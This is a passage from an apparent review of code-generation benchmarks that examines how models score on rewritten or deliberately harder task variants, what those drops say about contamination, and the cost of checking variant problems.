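### Rewritten problems and newer models

Recent models also do worse on altered code tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper suggests that the models had overfitted to the original tasks. It does not report the drop for a model that hadn't trained on those tasks, so some of the decline may come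 from the altered tasks being harder.

*RepoReasoner* (2026) rewrote code without changing its logic and asked models to predict its output. GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 66.6% to 58.8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69.1% to 65.0%. The paper attributes these drops to memorisation, but unfamiliar code may simply be harder to follow. The paper also mentions that some rewritten code had invalid attributes, so faulty rewrites may have caused some of the failures.

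Other researchers now make problems harder on purpose. *AlgoBench* (2026) changes a problem so that the original algorithm no longer suffices. *BenchEvolver* (2026) does the same to LiveCodeBench problems by altering the reference solution first and then writing a description and tests to match. These are some of its results on LiveCodeBench's hard problems:

| Model | 43 originals | 55 harder versions |
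|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 74.4% | 58.6% |

These drops cannot measure contamination, because BenchEvolver keeps a new problem only if it lowers the scores of chosen target models. The choice of targets may also affect the ranking. The targets for the hard problems were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen-3.7-Max, which was not a target, rose from last of eight models to second. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was also not a target, had the largest drop.

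The method solves saturation. The final benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus, has 64 harder versions and 27 originals, and scores range from 27.5% to 62.6%. But it has only 91 problems, fewer than HumanEval. Using Miller's variances, the minimum detectable effect is about 12 points even with four answers per problem, so GPT-5.5's lead of 3.5 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro could easily be due to chance.

### What checking costs

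A reworded problem can keep its old solution and tests, but the new description has to be checked to make sure it still asks for the same thing. DyCodeEval does this by asking a language model whether the two descriptions mean the same and whether the old solution solves the new problem. In manually checked samples, 95% of the variants were consistent when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rewriting and 83% when the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku did. At those rates, a set of 164 problems would contain about 8 faulty ones with Sonnet and 28 with Haiku, enough to hide most differences between good models.

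A changed task also needs a new solution and new tests. For EvoEval, GPT-4 solved each problem, refined the description and solved it again. If the two programs gave different outputs, it revised the description. Since GPT-4 could make the same mistake twice, Xia and colleagues also examined every problem by hand. BenchEvolver, which starts from the solution instead of the description, compares the new reference solution with a slow, simple program written from the description alone. A language model later reviewed one set of BenchEvolver's problems and judged 97.7% of them valid, compared with 79.3% when the same rewriting model started from the description.

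A rewritten problem also keeps any bugs in the original solution or tests it reuses. Spiesberger and colleagues found bugs in six of the 427 MBPP problems they paraphrased.

Making one new version of each HumanEval problem takes much less time than writing a new set. At the 11 minutes per description that Siddiq and colleagues needed, reading 164 descriptions takes about 30 hours, while writing 164 new problems at one an hour takes 164 hours. Expert questions can cost far more than these problems. Sun and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 448 science questions, cost over $120,000, or about $270 per question.

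Using variants to gain precision is less efficient. Reading 1,640 descriptions would take about 300 hours, and at r = 0.7 the variants would add only as much precision as 61 new problems added to the original 164. Writing 61 new problems would take about 61 hours at one hour each, or 305 hours at ClassEval's rate of five hours each.
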